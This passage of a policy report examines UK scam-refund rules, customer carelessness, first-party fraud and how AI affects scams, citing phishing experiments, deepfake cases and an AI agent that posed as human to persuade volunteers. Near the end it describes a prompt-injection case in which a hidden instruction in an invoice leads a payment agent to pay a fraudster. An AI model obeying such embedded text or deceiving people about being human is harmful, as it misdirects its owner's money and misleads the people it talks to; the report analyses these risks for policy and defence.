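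Because of the £100 excess, refunds reduce customers' incentive to be careful much less for small payments than for large ones. A customer who pays £150 for trainers that never arrive can still lose two-thirds of the money.

Yet some banks that Frontier Economics interviewed for its evaluation of the UK refund rule worried most about small purchases. One complained that people buying expensive trainers from strangers on Facebook Marketplace "won't bother to check". Banks can discourage this by deducting the excess, but many choose not to. Among firms that had signed the voluntary code, only five of eleven deduct it, compared with nine of the ten that had not signed. (Frontier Economics counts TSB as a signatory because it already refunded most victims.)

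### What carelessness would look like

Scam figures alone cannot show whether customers have become careless, because they also depend on banks' safeguards. Frontier Economics found that losses to the scams the rule covers fell by about a fifth after it took effect. Better safeguards might have caused the whole fall while customers stayed as careful as before. Or safeguards might have cut losses by 30% while careless customers pushed the remainder up by a seventh, giving the same overall fall (0.7 × 8/7 = 0.8).

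Frontier Economics therefore looked for more specific signs, such as customers who claim repeatedly. The share of claims from people who had claimed before has risen, but the rise began before October 2024 and does not seem to have sped up since. Some increase is inevitable because the longer a bank keeps records, the more of its customers will have an earlier claim on file. The measure also misses anyone who claims from a different bank each time.

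Several banks said that if refunds made customers careless, it would show up first in cheap purchases. Frontier Economics found that the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of low-value scams. This fits the banks' suspicion, but criminals switching to payments small enough to escape notice could also explain it.

Interviews were inconclusive. Consumer groups said there was "no evidence whatsoever" of widespread moral hazard. The bank that complained about trainers admitted that it could not prove its case, though it had no doubt that customers had lost a reason to be careful. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers' caution had changed.

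### Why a low rejection rate proves little

In the rule's first year, banks rejected about 3% of claims by value, and 4% by number, because the customer had not met the standard of caution. One might expect a higher figure if refunds had made people careless. The Payment Systems Regulator has said there is no evidence of significant moral hazard, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment* (2026).

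But the rejection rate is a poor measure of care. Nobody recorded it before October 2024, so it cannot show whether customers were more careful before then. It also depends heavily on which firm judges the claim. One firm rejected 28% of its claims by value on this ground, while most of the larger banks rejected less than 1% or none. Customers' care is unlikely to vary that much between banks. One bank said it had never used the exception because of the "extremely high threshold" for proving gross negligence.

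The standard also covers the customer's behaviour after the scam. Among firms that reject claims under it, the most common reason is that the customer did not answer the bank's questions about the claim, which doesn't show how carefully she checked the payee. The share of claims that banks reject because a customer ignored a warning must therefore be well below 3%. That could mean that customers are careful, that warnings are too vague to count, or that banks think they would lose the argument.

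Better records would help answer this question. The Payment Systems Regulator is considering changes to the data banks must report, and it could ask them to record whether each victim saw a specific warning and what the victim did next.

### TSB's guarantee

TSB promised in 2019 to refund innocent victims of fraud, more than five years before refunds became compulsory. BEUC says the bank refunded 98% of cases, saw no sign of moral hazard and had lower fraud losses than the industry average. In one respect this is better evidence than the national rule provides, because TSB has had longer to observe its customers.

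The evidence from TSB is still weak. BEUC campaigns for refunds and does not explain how TSB measured its customers' caution. The bank's own efforts to stop scams could have reduced losses even if customers became slightly less careful. The 98% is also a share of cases, whereas the regulator found that TSB refunded about 80% of the money its customers lost in 2023. Both figures could be right if the bank refused mainly large claims, or if the figures cover different periods or kinds of fraud.

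The experience of one bank, TSB, counts against the more alarming predictions. If guaranteed refunds made customers reckless, TSB would probably have struggled to keep its losses below average for long.

### Customers who invent a scam

Refunds also create an opportunity for first-party fraud, in which a customer falsely claims to have been scammed. This is a separate problem from carelessness, since a customer who lies about a scam may be careful with her money. It can be very hard to detect, because a payment to an accomplice may look the same in the bank's records as a payment to a real scammer.

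Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value, and 0.2% by number, as first-party fraud, but they suspected it in more cases. Across 18 firms, suspected cases rose from an average of about 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 after it. The money involved rose much less, from £2.4m to £2.8m, so the average suspected claim fell from about £1,600 to less than £1,100.

All of this increase came from medium-sized and large firms that had not signed the voluntary code. Before October 2024, those firms refunded few victims, so a false claim had little chance of success. This pattern is consistent with the rule attracting some dishonest customers. But these firms also had to start examining many more claims, and may just have begun to notice lies they previously had no need to look for.

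Some banks say the five-day refund deadline forces them to pay doubtful claims. Consumer groups reply that a bank can pause the deadline to investigate, and that if it doesn't, its suspicions may not be well founded. The confirmed rate of false claims, 0.5%, is probably too low because undetected false claims are counted as genuine scams, but nobody knows by how much.

A larger grey area lies between scams and ordinary disputes with sellers. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, banks turn down another £16 of claims as civil disputes. Some banks fear that customers have begun to use the rule like chargeback on cards, to claim refunds for goods that disappoint them. There are no earlier figures to show whether these claims have become more common.

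### Few customers know about the rule

A refund rule can make customers less careful only if they know about it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) found that only 23% of adults and 24% of recent victims had heard of the rule, and just 4% of adults were sure they had. (Frontier Economics dates this survey to January 2025, but the survey's own report dates it to August.) The rule's first year therefore provides little evidence about whether refunds make people careless. Any effect could grow if the regulator makes more people aware of their rights.

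But customers' caution depends on whether they expect a refund, and they can expect one without knowing the law. About 27% of adults were confident that they would get their money back if they sent it to a fraudster, compared with 53% of victims who had already received a refund. Banks also worry that they can no longer get customers' attention by frightening them, because the warning "you could lose your money" is less true than it was. This could weaken warnings even for customers who know nothing about the rule.

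If refunds make people careless, the effect is most likely to appear among refunded victims, who expect refunds more than other people do, although they have also learned what a scam looks like. In the survey, 62% of them said they had become hesitant about buying from sellers they didn't recognise, compared with 76% of victims who got nothing back. Opponents of refunds could interpret this gap as lost caution. Supporters could interpret it as restored confidence, since most unfamiliar sellers are honest and people who avoid them all miss out on good purchases. The survey results can't show which interpretation is right, because victims were not asked whether they could now recognise a dishonest seller.

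### Do refunds restore victims' trust?

The ten-minute online survey began with a representative sample of 1,012 adults, of whom 73 said they had fallen for an authorised scam since November 2024. The researchers recruited more victims to bring that group to 506. People decided for themselves whether they had been victims, so some may have confused these scams with card fraud. About 60% of the victims had lost less than £200.

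Half of the victims who got a refund said they trusted their bank more than before the fraud, as did 32% of those who got no refund. The Payment Systems Regulator (2025) presented the first figure as evidence that refunds have a positive effect on trust, but the second would be odd if refunds were the main cause. Some victims without refunds may have liked how their bank handled the case, or may have blamed themselves. When asked how much they trusted their bank now, victims with and without refunds did not differ significantly. These answers are probably more reliable, because people may not remember accurately how they felt before the fraud.

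The two groups also differ in other ways. The victims without a refund include both people whose banks refused them and people who never tried to get one, who made up about half of the group. Of those who hadn't tried, 46% did not know it was possible or thought the money was beyond recovery, 36% thought the amount was too small, and 32% thought the scam was their own fault.

About a fifth of all the victims in the survey, 109 people, had not tried to claim a refund. Frontier Economics and the regulator have both described this as half of all victims, but the question went only to those who had gone without a refund. About 56% of victims told their bank about the fraud, and 71% of those got at least some money back.

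A refund does not undo all the harm. In Frontier Economics' figures from the survey, 49% of victims trusted other people less, 21% felt depressed or anxious and 18% felt less safe. Only 15% reported no long-term effect. Among victims who got no refund, 58% trusted other people less. Half of all victims nevertheless agreed that the fraud had minimal impact on them, so many of these lasting effects are probably mild.

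#### Confidence in instant payments

Refunds might also reassure people who have never been victims and make them more willing to use instant payments. Frontier Economics did not measure this directly but thinks any effect is probably small because few people know about the rule. The number of Faster Payments rose by 12% in the rule's first year and their value by 8%, but both were already growing. One consumer group reported that 71% of the victims it supported trusted their banks more because of the scheme. Those victims had help with their claims, so others may feel differently.

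Irish customers have no general right to a refund for fraudulent payments they approved, so they have less to gain than British customers from reporting the fraud. In Ireland, 38% of fraud victims never report it, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *New Central Bank research reveals one in three Irish adults have experienced fraud*. In the British survey, 26% had not reported the fraud to anyone, but the Irish figure also covers other kinds of fraud, so comparing the two is not a fair test of how refunds affect reporting.

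More than 10% of Irish people reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). A review that the Central Bank published on 4 December 2026 put losses to authorised scams at €74.8m, more than 45% of all payment fraud by value. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* reports that the review told banks and payment firms to investigate every suspected case promptly, trace lost funds, compensate customers where appropriate and give vulnerable people more support. The review did not measure trust, but most of the failings these instructions address would give a victim good reason to lose it, and a right to a refund would correct only some of them.

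### The same loss at different banks

Refunds could even damage trust if victims learn that others with the same loss got more back. In the first nine months of 2025, the share of scam losses that British banks refunded ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another. Firms that had signed the voluntary code refunded 73% on average, and the others 35%.

The range overstates how differently banks treat similar victims. Some include payments to crypto exchanges or to the customer's own accounts in their losses, although the rule doesn't cover them, and some have had trouble reporting the data correctly. But banks also make different decisions when the rule leaves room for judgement:

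- Five firms rejected 20% of claims by value as civil disputes, while others rejected 2% or less.
- One firm classed 38% of claims as coming from vulnerable customers, while another classed only 2% that way.
- Some firms voluntarily refunded almost everything above the £85,000 cap, and others refunded nothing above it.

The woman in Case A could therefore get back all or nearly all of her money from one bank and nothing from another that judged her grossly negligent. A consumer group described two cases with the same facts: "Bank A refunded within five days, and Bank B has flatly refused". Sometimes one department of a bank overturns another department's decision.

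The regulator publishes figures that customers could use to find a bank that treats scam victims better, though only for the largest banking groups, and Frontier Economics doubts that the figures have much effect on which bank people choose. Most customers probably discover how their bank handles scams only when they need a refund. Complaints suggest that some banks handle claims badly. At most firms, one or two claims in every hundred lead to a complaint to the ombudsman, but at four firms that had not signed the code, between four and thirteen do.

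How a bank questions customers also matters. An interviewee described a victim whose bank had treated her "as if she was a criminal". Banks need to question people to catch false claims, so a stricter search for first-party fraud would probably subject more honest victims to this treatment.

### Held payments and closed accounts

Most customers will never claim a refund, but many will encounter the safeguards that banks have added to avoid paying refunds. One bank said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Banks say they concentrate on riskier payments, such as those to crypto firms or foreign accounts, and on customers whom scammers are likely to target. One singled out elderly people with large balances who were not confident with technology. The safeguards may protect these customers, but also make them wait longer for their own money.

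Businesses can suffer more than individuals when a bank holds a payment, because staff or suppliers may be waiting for it. Banks have also added steps to "open banking" payments, which a customer starts from a shop's website or another company's app. Some of these payments now involve up to 16 screens. A company with an interest in the service says the share of customers who completed a payment fell by about 10 percentage points after one bank began asking them to use a card reader when they first paid a shop this way.

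In the regulator's survey, 83% of adults said they would accept slight delays in return for security, and the ombudsman has received relatively few complaints about delays. Some people who complained about being questioned later thanked their bank for it. But people who accept slight delays in a survey may still object when their house purchase is held up, and banks gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they stop.

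Losing an account is more serious. Receiving banks have a new reason to freeze or close any account that might belong to a mule, and they sometimes get it wrong. One consumer organisation described a bank restricting the account of a woman who could barely leave home and depended on online banking. Frontier Economics concludes that the risk of banks shutting out honest customers is limited, partly because several large banks said they had not needed to change their checks. This is weak evidence because banks may not know how often they are wrong, and their data are unlikely to include people who cannot open an account. British banks closed roughly 238,000 suspected mule accounts in 2025. If only 1% of those closures were mistakes, almost 2,400 honest customers lost an account.

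### How to separate refunds from falling fraud

After October 2024, British victims received more refunds, and fraud covered by the rule fell. If trust in banks had risen, either change could have caused it. Repeating the survey every year cannot separate the two effects, because the refunds, the amount of fraud and the mix of victims can all change between surveys.

An experiment could test whether refunds make customers careless or build trust. A bank could tell a randomly chosen group of customers clearly about their right to a refund and give the rest only its usual information. Both groups would face the same criminals and have the same safeguards, so any later difference in caution or trust would come from knowing about refunds. Few customers know about this right, so the message would be new to most who received it.

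The bank would need more than 300,000 customers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10% rise in scams, because only about one British adult in 200 has a recorded scam each year. Reactions to warnings would be much easier to study. If 20% of customers (an invented figure) normally cancelled a payment after a specific warning, about 6,000 warned customers in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 18%. The bank could also measure how well customers spot harmless fake scams, which the economics blogger suggests banks send out, with rewards for those who spot them.

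This experiment would test the effect of expecting a refund, but not of receiving one. Some claims staff are stricter than others, so if a bank gives each new claim to whoever is free, whether a borderline victim gets her money back is partly luck. To test the effect of receiving a refund, researchers could compare victims whose claims went to strict and lenient staff in the same month, and check a year later how much they trusted the bank, how they used instant payments and whether they had fallen for another scam.

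## How much AI adds to scams

AI could increase losses by making scam attempts cheaper, making each attempt more convincing, or letting software hold the long conversations that now occupy most of a scam gang's staff. Which of these happens matters when choosing a liability rule. In the invented example with four rules, doubling the number of attempts changed the rules' ranking, and making scams more convincing made it pointless for customers to do their own checks.

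### Cheaper attempts

Criminals have long had to choose between sending everybody the same message and taking the time to tailor one to a particular victim. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI removes the need to choose. The researchers sent harmless phishing emails to about 7,700 staff at one university and counted how many clicked the link. For the personalised emails, software searched the web for each email address. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then summarised what it had found about the person and wrote an email to match. The researchers also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand.

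| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 100 | 24.2% |

AI made personalised emails much cheaper to produce. It wrote 4,010 of them for about $120, or 3 cents each, whereas people needed nearly 12 hours to write 100. If a writer earned $10 an hour (a wage assumed for illustration), each human-written email would cost $1.20. The human-written emails drew clicks more than twice as often, but each click would still cost about $5, compared with about 30 cents for the AI emails. AI gave no advantage with generic emails, which were already almost free because a criminal can write one and copy it.

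The university had told staff that an exercise was coming, which probably reduced the click rates. It also let the emails bypass its spam filter, but the filter might not have stopped many of them, because it flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested it on.

A click is also a long way from an authorised payment, because the criminal still has to talk the victim into sending the money.

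Tools other than AI also make scams easier to start. Britain's National Assessment Centre (2025) describes criminals renting or selling phishing kits, spoofing software and tutorials to one another through Telegram channels and dark-web markets. A beginner can buy much of this without using AI.

### More convincing attempts

Some experiments suggest that AI now writes as persuasively as an expert. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person helped the AI. With only about 25 people in each group, one click moves the rate by four points, so the trial cannot show that AI and experts are exactly equal. But both had click rates too far above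 the control group's for the difference to be luck.

Czybik and colleagues found that people wrote much better personalised emails than AI did. One likely reason is that the researchers used small models that anyone can download, to imitate a criminal who wants to hide from AI companies. Those models are now well behind the best.

How much AI helps a criminal depends on what they did before. A skilled writer mainly saves time, but most criminals are not expert writers. Someone who used to send generic emails might get two or three times as many clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found personalised AI emails more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails.

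These trials tested text, but the scams in Cases A and B rely on a synthetic voice and face. The best-known theft of this kind came to light in Hong Kong in February 2024. An employee of a multinational engineering firm paid out about $25m after joining a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like senior executives. (*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or $3.2m, but the CNN headline it cites gives $25 million.) Refund rules for consumers, such as the UK's, would not have helped a multinational.

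The Hong Kong theft proves that a live deepfake can work, but it doesn't show how common such thefts are. British losses to "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as a senior manager to get an employee to pay, fell to a record low in 2025 (UK Finance, 2026).

### Conversations without staff

Romance scams and many investment scams take weeks of messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in the guarded compounds of Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and befriended them. Once a victim trusted them, they handed the victim over to senior staff, who took the money.

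From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to generate replies to victims' messages, polish their own drafts and translate them into languages they did not speak. Gangs also used face-swapping software for short video calls. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than AI would.

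To test whether AI could replace those workers, the researchers ran a week-long trial on WhatsApp. Each of 22 volunteers chatted with two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were people. One was an AI agent that made typing errors, waited before answering and got back in touch after a silence. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

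This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because they correspond to only ten people and four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours' training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, so they were probably worse at this than practised scammers. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also very different from sending a stranger £40,000.

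The trial does show that software built on models that are now out of date could keep up the pretence of being human for a week. Some volunteers became suspicious, but nearly all of them ended up believing that their partner was human. One asked outright, and accepted the answer that "he" was typing between work projects.

Automation would probably save gangs less than the 87% figure implies. Replacing the workers who befriend victims with free software would cut the Myanmar division's wage bill by 87% if everyone there cost the same, but senior staff presumably cost more than trafficked workers. The remaining 40 or so people would also have to take and launder the money from every extra victim the software found.

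Gangs do not seem short of labour either. A US congressional report estimates that scam centres in Burma, Laos and Cambodia hold as many as 300,000 trafficked workers, according to FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*. Avoiding police raids may be a stronger motive for automation, since software does not need a compound to house workers. The price comparison may also change, since the interviews ended in 2025 and AI has been getting cheaper.

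### What the official figures count

The City of London Police, the lead force for fraud in the UK, counts reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor. These rose from 193 in the year to March 2025 to 956 in the following year, and the losses rose from £1.2m to £9.6m. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London security think tank, cites the police's full assessment for a 370% rise in reports, but the published counts give 395%.

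Either way, the increase starts from a very low base. According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, the national reporting service recorded 299,046 frauds in the year to March 2025, so about one report in 1,500 mentioned AI. Even the later £9.6m is small compared with the £879.8m that victims lost to investment fraud alone in 2025, as reported in the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026).

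Victims can report AI only if they notice it. The man in Case B might eventually read that the celebrity video was a deepfake. The woman in Case A may never learn that the caller's voice was synthetic, and someone who buys concert tickets from a stranger who writes fluently cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages. But the number of reports that mention AI can also rise without any change in crime, because news coverage makes people more likely to suspect it. The police also replaced their reporting service in December 2025, which may have affected what victims recorded.

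The FBI's report on online crime in 2025 was its first with a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with reported losses of $893m, about 4% of the $20.9bn reported lost to all online crime. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Older adults lost $352m of the $893m, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

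Of the $8.6bn lost to investment scams, $632m was counted as AI losses. Some of the other scams probably used no AI, so the difference does not justify the inference in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* that most victims cannot recognise AI.

The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3bn, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group raises the total for all online crime by about the same factor to allow for people who never report, so the adjustment does not account for victims who report the crime but do not know that it involved AI.

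The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recorded fraud losses of about $16bn in 2025, up about 25%. Reports rose 15%, from 2.6 million to 3 million, according to FTC testimony, so the average loss per report also grew. These totals do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

Even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not measure how much AI added, because it would include scams that would have succeeded without it. If nearly every gang uses a chatbot to translate its messages, for example, the count will include nearly every scam.

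### Impersonation scams fell in Britain

British losses to criminals posing as banks, the police or other organisations fell by 12% in 2025, and the number of cases fell by 11%, according to UK Finance. These are scams like Case A, in which cloned voices ought to help criminals most. Losses rose by 40% for investment scams, 23% for romance scams and 20% for purchase scams.

One explanation is that banks have become better at spotting "safe account" payments, which tend to be sudden and large, but still struggle when a customer believes in an investment and vouches for it. The American figures are consistent with this. US banks seldom have to refund deceived customers, and reported losses to people posing as businesses rose from $866m to nearly $1bn, with bank impersonators taking the most. Losses to those posing as government officials rose from $789m to about $920m. AI may have helped impersonators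 in both countries while British defences more than offset this, but the countries differ in too many ways for this to be certain.

The British increases came mostly from more victims, not larger losses per victim. Cases of investment fraud rose by 26% and the average loss by about 11%. Romance cases rose by 22%, and the average loss hardly changed. This would be expected if AI mainly made attempts cheaper, but it could also mean that more people report fraud. The police recorded 29% more romance frauds in 2025 and thought that greater confidence in reporting explained part of the rise, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year*.

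UK Finance says AI has made it easier for criminals to get into fraud, and City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links the 2025 increase in losses to this. But the same article shows that authorised scams cost British victims slightly more in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, than in 2025. If AI has greatly increased the number or success of scams since then, something else has held losses down.

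In Australia, reports of text-message scams fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud* by the ACCC, the country's consumer regulator, even though AI can write a scam text for almost nothing. Losses to scams that reached victims online rose by 21%. Criminals may have moved to websites and social media because firms there block fewer of their messages, in which case the cost of writing a message hardly matters.

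### Accounts, recruits and arrests

A criminal who persuades twice as many victims gains little if he cannot collect their money. Every payment needs a mule account that is still open, and each new account carries some risk of exposure. If accounts were scarce, AI that made persuasion easier would mostly raise the price of accounts.

The leak from the scam call centres gives a rough idea of how scarce mule accounts were. A gang is not facing a severe shortage if it can order an account while the victim waits, as Mark's scammers did, and keep more than 80% of the money after paying the supplier's fee. Accounts could become scarcer if AI greatly increased the number of victims, or if banks got better at closing accounts. But AI might also help criminals open accounts with forged documents. A rise in the fee would be a good early sign that difficulty cashing out was limiting the growth of scams.

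The epidemic-style model that Tijani and colleagues fitted to Canadian fraud reports, in which the supply of scammers matters most, sums up in one number how readily scamming spreads:

R₀ = βψN ÷ [(γ + ψ)(μ + λ − δ)]

N is the population, β the rate at which people fall for scams, ψ the rate at which victims become scammers themselves, and γ the rate at which victims learn to resist. The last bracket is the rate at which scammers quit (μ) plus the rate at which police catch them (λ), minus the rate at which new ones join (δ). Making people 1% easier to deceive raises R₀ by 1%. A 1% rise in recruitment raises it by about 4%, and a 1% rise in quitting or arrests lowers it by about 2.5%.

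Recruitment has such a large effect because the formula's last bracket subtracts it from a sum that is not much larger. With the fitted rates, the bracket is 0.0166 + 0.0160 − 0.0261, or about 0.0065, so a small change in recruitment changes the bracket by a large proportion. But the data count only victims, and the fit puts recruitment between 0.015 and 0.040. At 0.015, with the other rates unchanged, recruitment would matter slightly less than how easily people are fooled. Above about 0.033, the bracket becomes negative and the formula stops making sense.

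The model also leaves out profit, so its gangs do not recruit more people when victims become easier to deceive. It does not include AI either, but if software can do a recruit's job, cheap AI would act like faster recruitment, and arrests would not remove the software. On this reading, the model gives more reason to worry about AI that holds conversations than about AI that writes better emails.

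### Banks' own use of AI

Banks use AI as well. Mastercard supplies a system that scores a payment for signs of fraud before the money moves, so the sending bank can pause or block the payment. Jagtiani and colleagues think such tools can help mainly by identifying doubtful payments early and slowing them down, which gives staff time to step in.

Most of their results are hypothetical. They imagine a regional bank that receives 800 alerts a day, about 90% of them false. An AI assistant halves the number of alerts staff must review and cuts the time for each from 15 minutes to nine, which would reduce the daily work from 200 hours to 60. To support the halving, they cite a software company's page about sorting computer-security logs, a very different task from working out whether a customer has been deceived.

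They also link a 2% fall in British authorised scam losses in 2024 to investment in real-time detection and other safeguards. Those losses then rose by 19% in 2025, when banks presumably still had the same tools. For unauthorised fraud, UK Finance says banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal in 2025. That figure covers all the banks' defences, not just AI. Unauthorised fraud is also easier to stop than authorised scams, because a customer whose card details have been stolen will readily tell the bank that she did not make the payment.

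Banks have an advantage over spam filters because, however persuasive the message, the payment that follows still shows the usual signs of a scam, such as a new payee. Software that looks for these signs does not need to recognise AI. But criminals could use AI to vary the payments they request and learn which ones get through. Jagtiani and colleagues also warn that fraud models trained on the same past data will miss the same new scams. They suggest that when a bank's models disagree about a payment, the bank should pause it and have a person review it.

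### Forecasts and the likely rate of growth

Earlier forecasts about criminals' use of AI have been easier to confirm than those about losses. In 2025 the National Assessment Centre called it "almost certain" that criminals would increasingly adopt generative AI. The insiders' accounts and the police count both support this forecast, but it did not cover how much money people would lose.

Experian, a credit-data company, warned in January 2026 that AI-powered scams would "explode" that year, according to a Fortune headline that Jagtiani and colleagues cite. British losses to authorised scams rose 22% in the first half of 2026, not much faster than the 19% rise in 2025.

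The consulting firm BCG makes a bolder estimate that once AI can run scams from start to finish, the cost of running them could fall by 90% or more and the number of successful scams could at least double. It does not show how it reached either number. A 90% fall would require AI to take over the befriending and also some of the senior staff's work, which Gressel and colleagues expect to remain a human job.

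Nobody can yet give a defensible range for how much AI has added to scam losses, because that requires an estimate of what losses would have been without it. The amount could be lower than the FBI's 4%, since some of those scams would have succeeded anyway. It could also be higher than the overall growth in losses, since better defences may have offset part of what AI added.

Growth in scams from all causes is easier to estimate. Recent increases in losses range from 19% a year for authorised scams in Britain to about 25% for all reported fraud in the United States. At those rates, losses would double in three to four years. Banks would find BCG's doubling much harder to cope with if it happened in one year.

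## Whether the legal tests work for deepfakes and AI agents

Most laws on scam losses require someone to examine each victim's claim. The result usually depends on whether the victim was careless, whether she authorised the payment, or whether the scam really happened. Lawmakers wrote those tests with a human criminal and a human victim in mind.

### Carelessness when the fake is convincing

In the UK and the EU, a bank can refuse some refunds if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent. A judge in a 1997 commercial case thought the phrase could cover "serious disregard of or an indifference to an obvious risk". A convincing fake makes the risk less obvious, so the same behaviour becomes less negligent as fakes improve.

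An ombudsman quoted that definition in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598937*, a decision about a call much like the one in Case A. In November 2024 a caller who claimed to work for Zempler Bank told an IT consultant, Mr C, that someone was trying to use his company's card. Mr C did not recognise the number, so he asked the caller to ring back from one belonging to the bank. The caller did, by faking the number displayed, and persuaded him to move £23,500 of the company's money to a "new account". Zempler refused a refund because Mr C had gone past four warnings:

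- a message that the bank would never ask him to transfer money to a safe account,
- a question about whether someone on the phone was asking him to pay, to which he probably answered no,
- a warning about fake bills, which appeared because he had said he was paying a bill, and
- a notice that the payee's name did not match.

The ombudsman ordered the bank to refund the company, less the excess. The warnings were a routine part of making a payment, and none mentioned fake phone numbers, which had convinced Mr C that the call was real. The caller also knew the app well enough to explain away each screen before it appeared.

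Because Mr C gave false answers, he never saw Zempler's clearest warning, which stated outright that the call was a scam. But the regulator has said that inaccurate answers do not automatically make a customer grossly negligent, and the ombudsman treated them as one factor among several. The ombudsman also rejected two simple versions of the gross negligence test. If it mattered only whether the criminal had fooled this particular customer, almost no victim could be grossly negligent, because every successful scam fools someone. The regulator's instruction to consider how the criminal manipulated the victim would be pointless if the test were only what a sensible person would have done.

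Nobody suggested that Mr C's caller used AI. A fake number and a skilled talker were enough to fool him, so the carelessness test was already hard for banks to use before voice cloning became common. The cloned voice in Case A changes little because the woman would not know a bank employee's voice anyway, though a clone of someone she knew would matter more. On the ombudsman's reasoning, she would probably get her £9,900.

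The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5746207* involved a deepfake. In summer 2024 Mrs K saw an advert in which a well-known entrepreneur appeared to recommend a cryptocurrency investment, and she lost £25,600 in five payments. An investigator thought that checking whether the entrepreneur was really involved would have exposed the scam. The ombudsman did not blame Mrs K for failing to check, because such videos can be very believable. But the ombudsman still had her bear half the loss, mainly because the scammer had told her to borrow the money and to mislead her lenders and her bank about what it was for.

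Mrs K's bank, Halifax, was then following the voluntary code, under which a victim needed a reasonable basis for believing in the investment. The current rule has no such condition. If the payments had gone to UK accounts she did not control, she would now be entitled to £25,500, unless Halifax had given her a specific warning and could show that she was grossly negligent to ignore it. Her lies to the bank would count against her, as Mr C's did.

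Mrs K also argued that her unfamiliarity with AI made her vulnerable. The ombudsman disagreed, partly because she did not think Mrs K was much less able than other people to recognise a deepfake. More convincing deepfakes may therefore make it easier for victims to show that their beliefs were reasonable, but harder to show that they were unusually susceptible.

A customer can still be careless in ignoring a warning if the warning does not depend on her spotting the deepfake. Suppose her bank holds the payment and tells her in its app that another customer reported the receiving account for fraud yesterday. That evidence is just as strong however convincing the scammer's voice is. A phone call from the bank would be less useful, because criminals can clone a bank employee's voice and she would have to guess which caller was real.

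British banks would not lose much if the lack-of-care test became useless. They rejected about 1,700 claims for lack of care in the first quarter of 2026 and accepted about 58,400 as refundable, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Accepting the 1,700 would have added about 3% to the number of refunds. The test may matter more to EU banks, because gross negligence will be one of their few defences against an uncapped refund when a criminal impersonates the bank. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) notes that an EU bank will have to invite the customer to explain herself before it finds gross negligence, and cannot hold her silence against her. The European Parliament's final vote on the regulation is due on 14 December 2026.

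### An agent that pays the wrong account

Authorisation is a harder problem because an AI agent can make a payment that its owner never sees. The third example is adapted from one by RUSI.

**Case C.** A firm with four employees lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails a £900 invoice in the name of a regular supplier. The file contains a hidden instruction to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to a mule account.

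This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the invoice as text, and can follow part of the invoice as if it were an instruction. RUSI's example is hypothetical, but criminals have already benefited from AI tools being misled in a simpler way. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up copies of it, and the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers. A shopper who pays one of these sites by bank transfer has made the payment herself, so the refund rule can treat it as an ordinary purchase scam.

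The owner in Case C has two possible routes to a refund under UK law. The first is to argue that the payment was unauthorised. But a payer can consent in advance without approving each payment, and her bank will argue that she did so when she let the agent pay invoices. She can reply that she agreed to let it pay her suppliers, not follow a stranger's instructions. The answer may depend on how she set up the agent. If she allowed it to pay only existing suppliers using verified account details, this payment was outside its authority. A general permission to choose payees would strengthen the bank's case.

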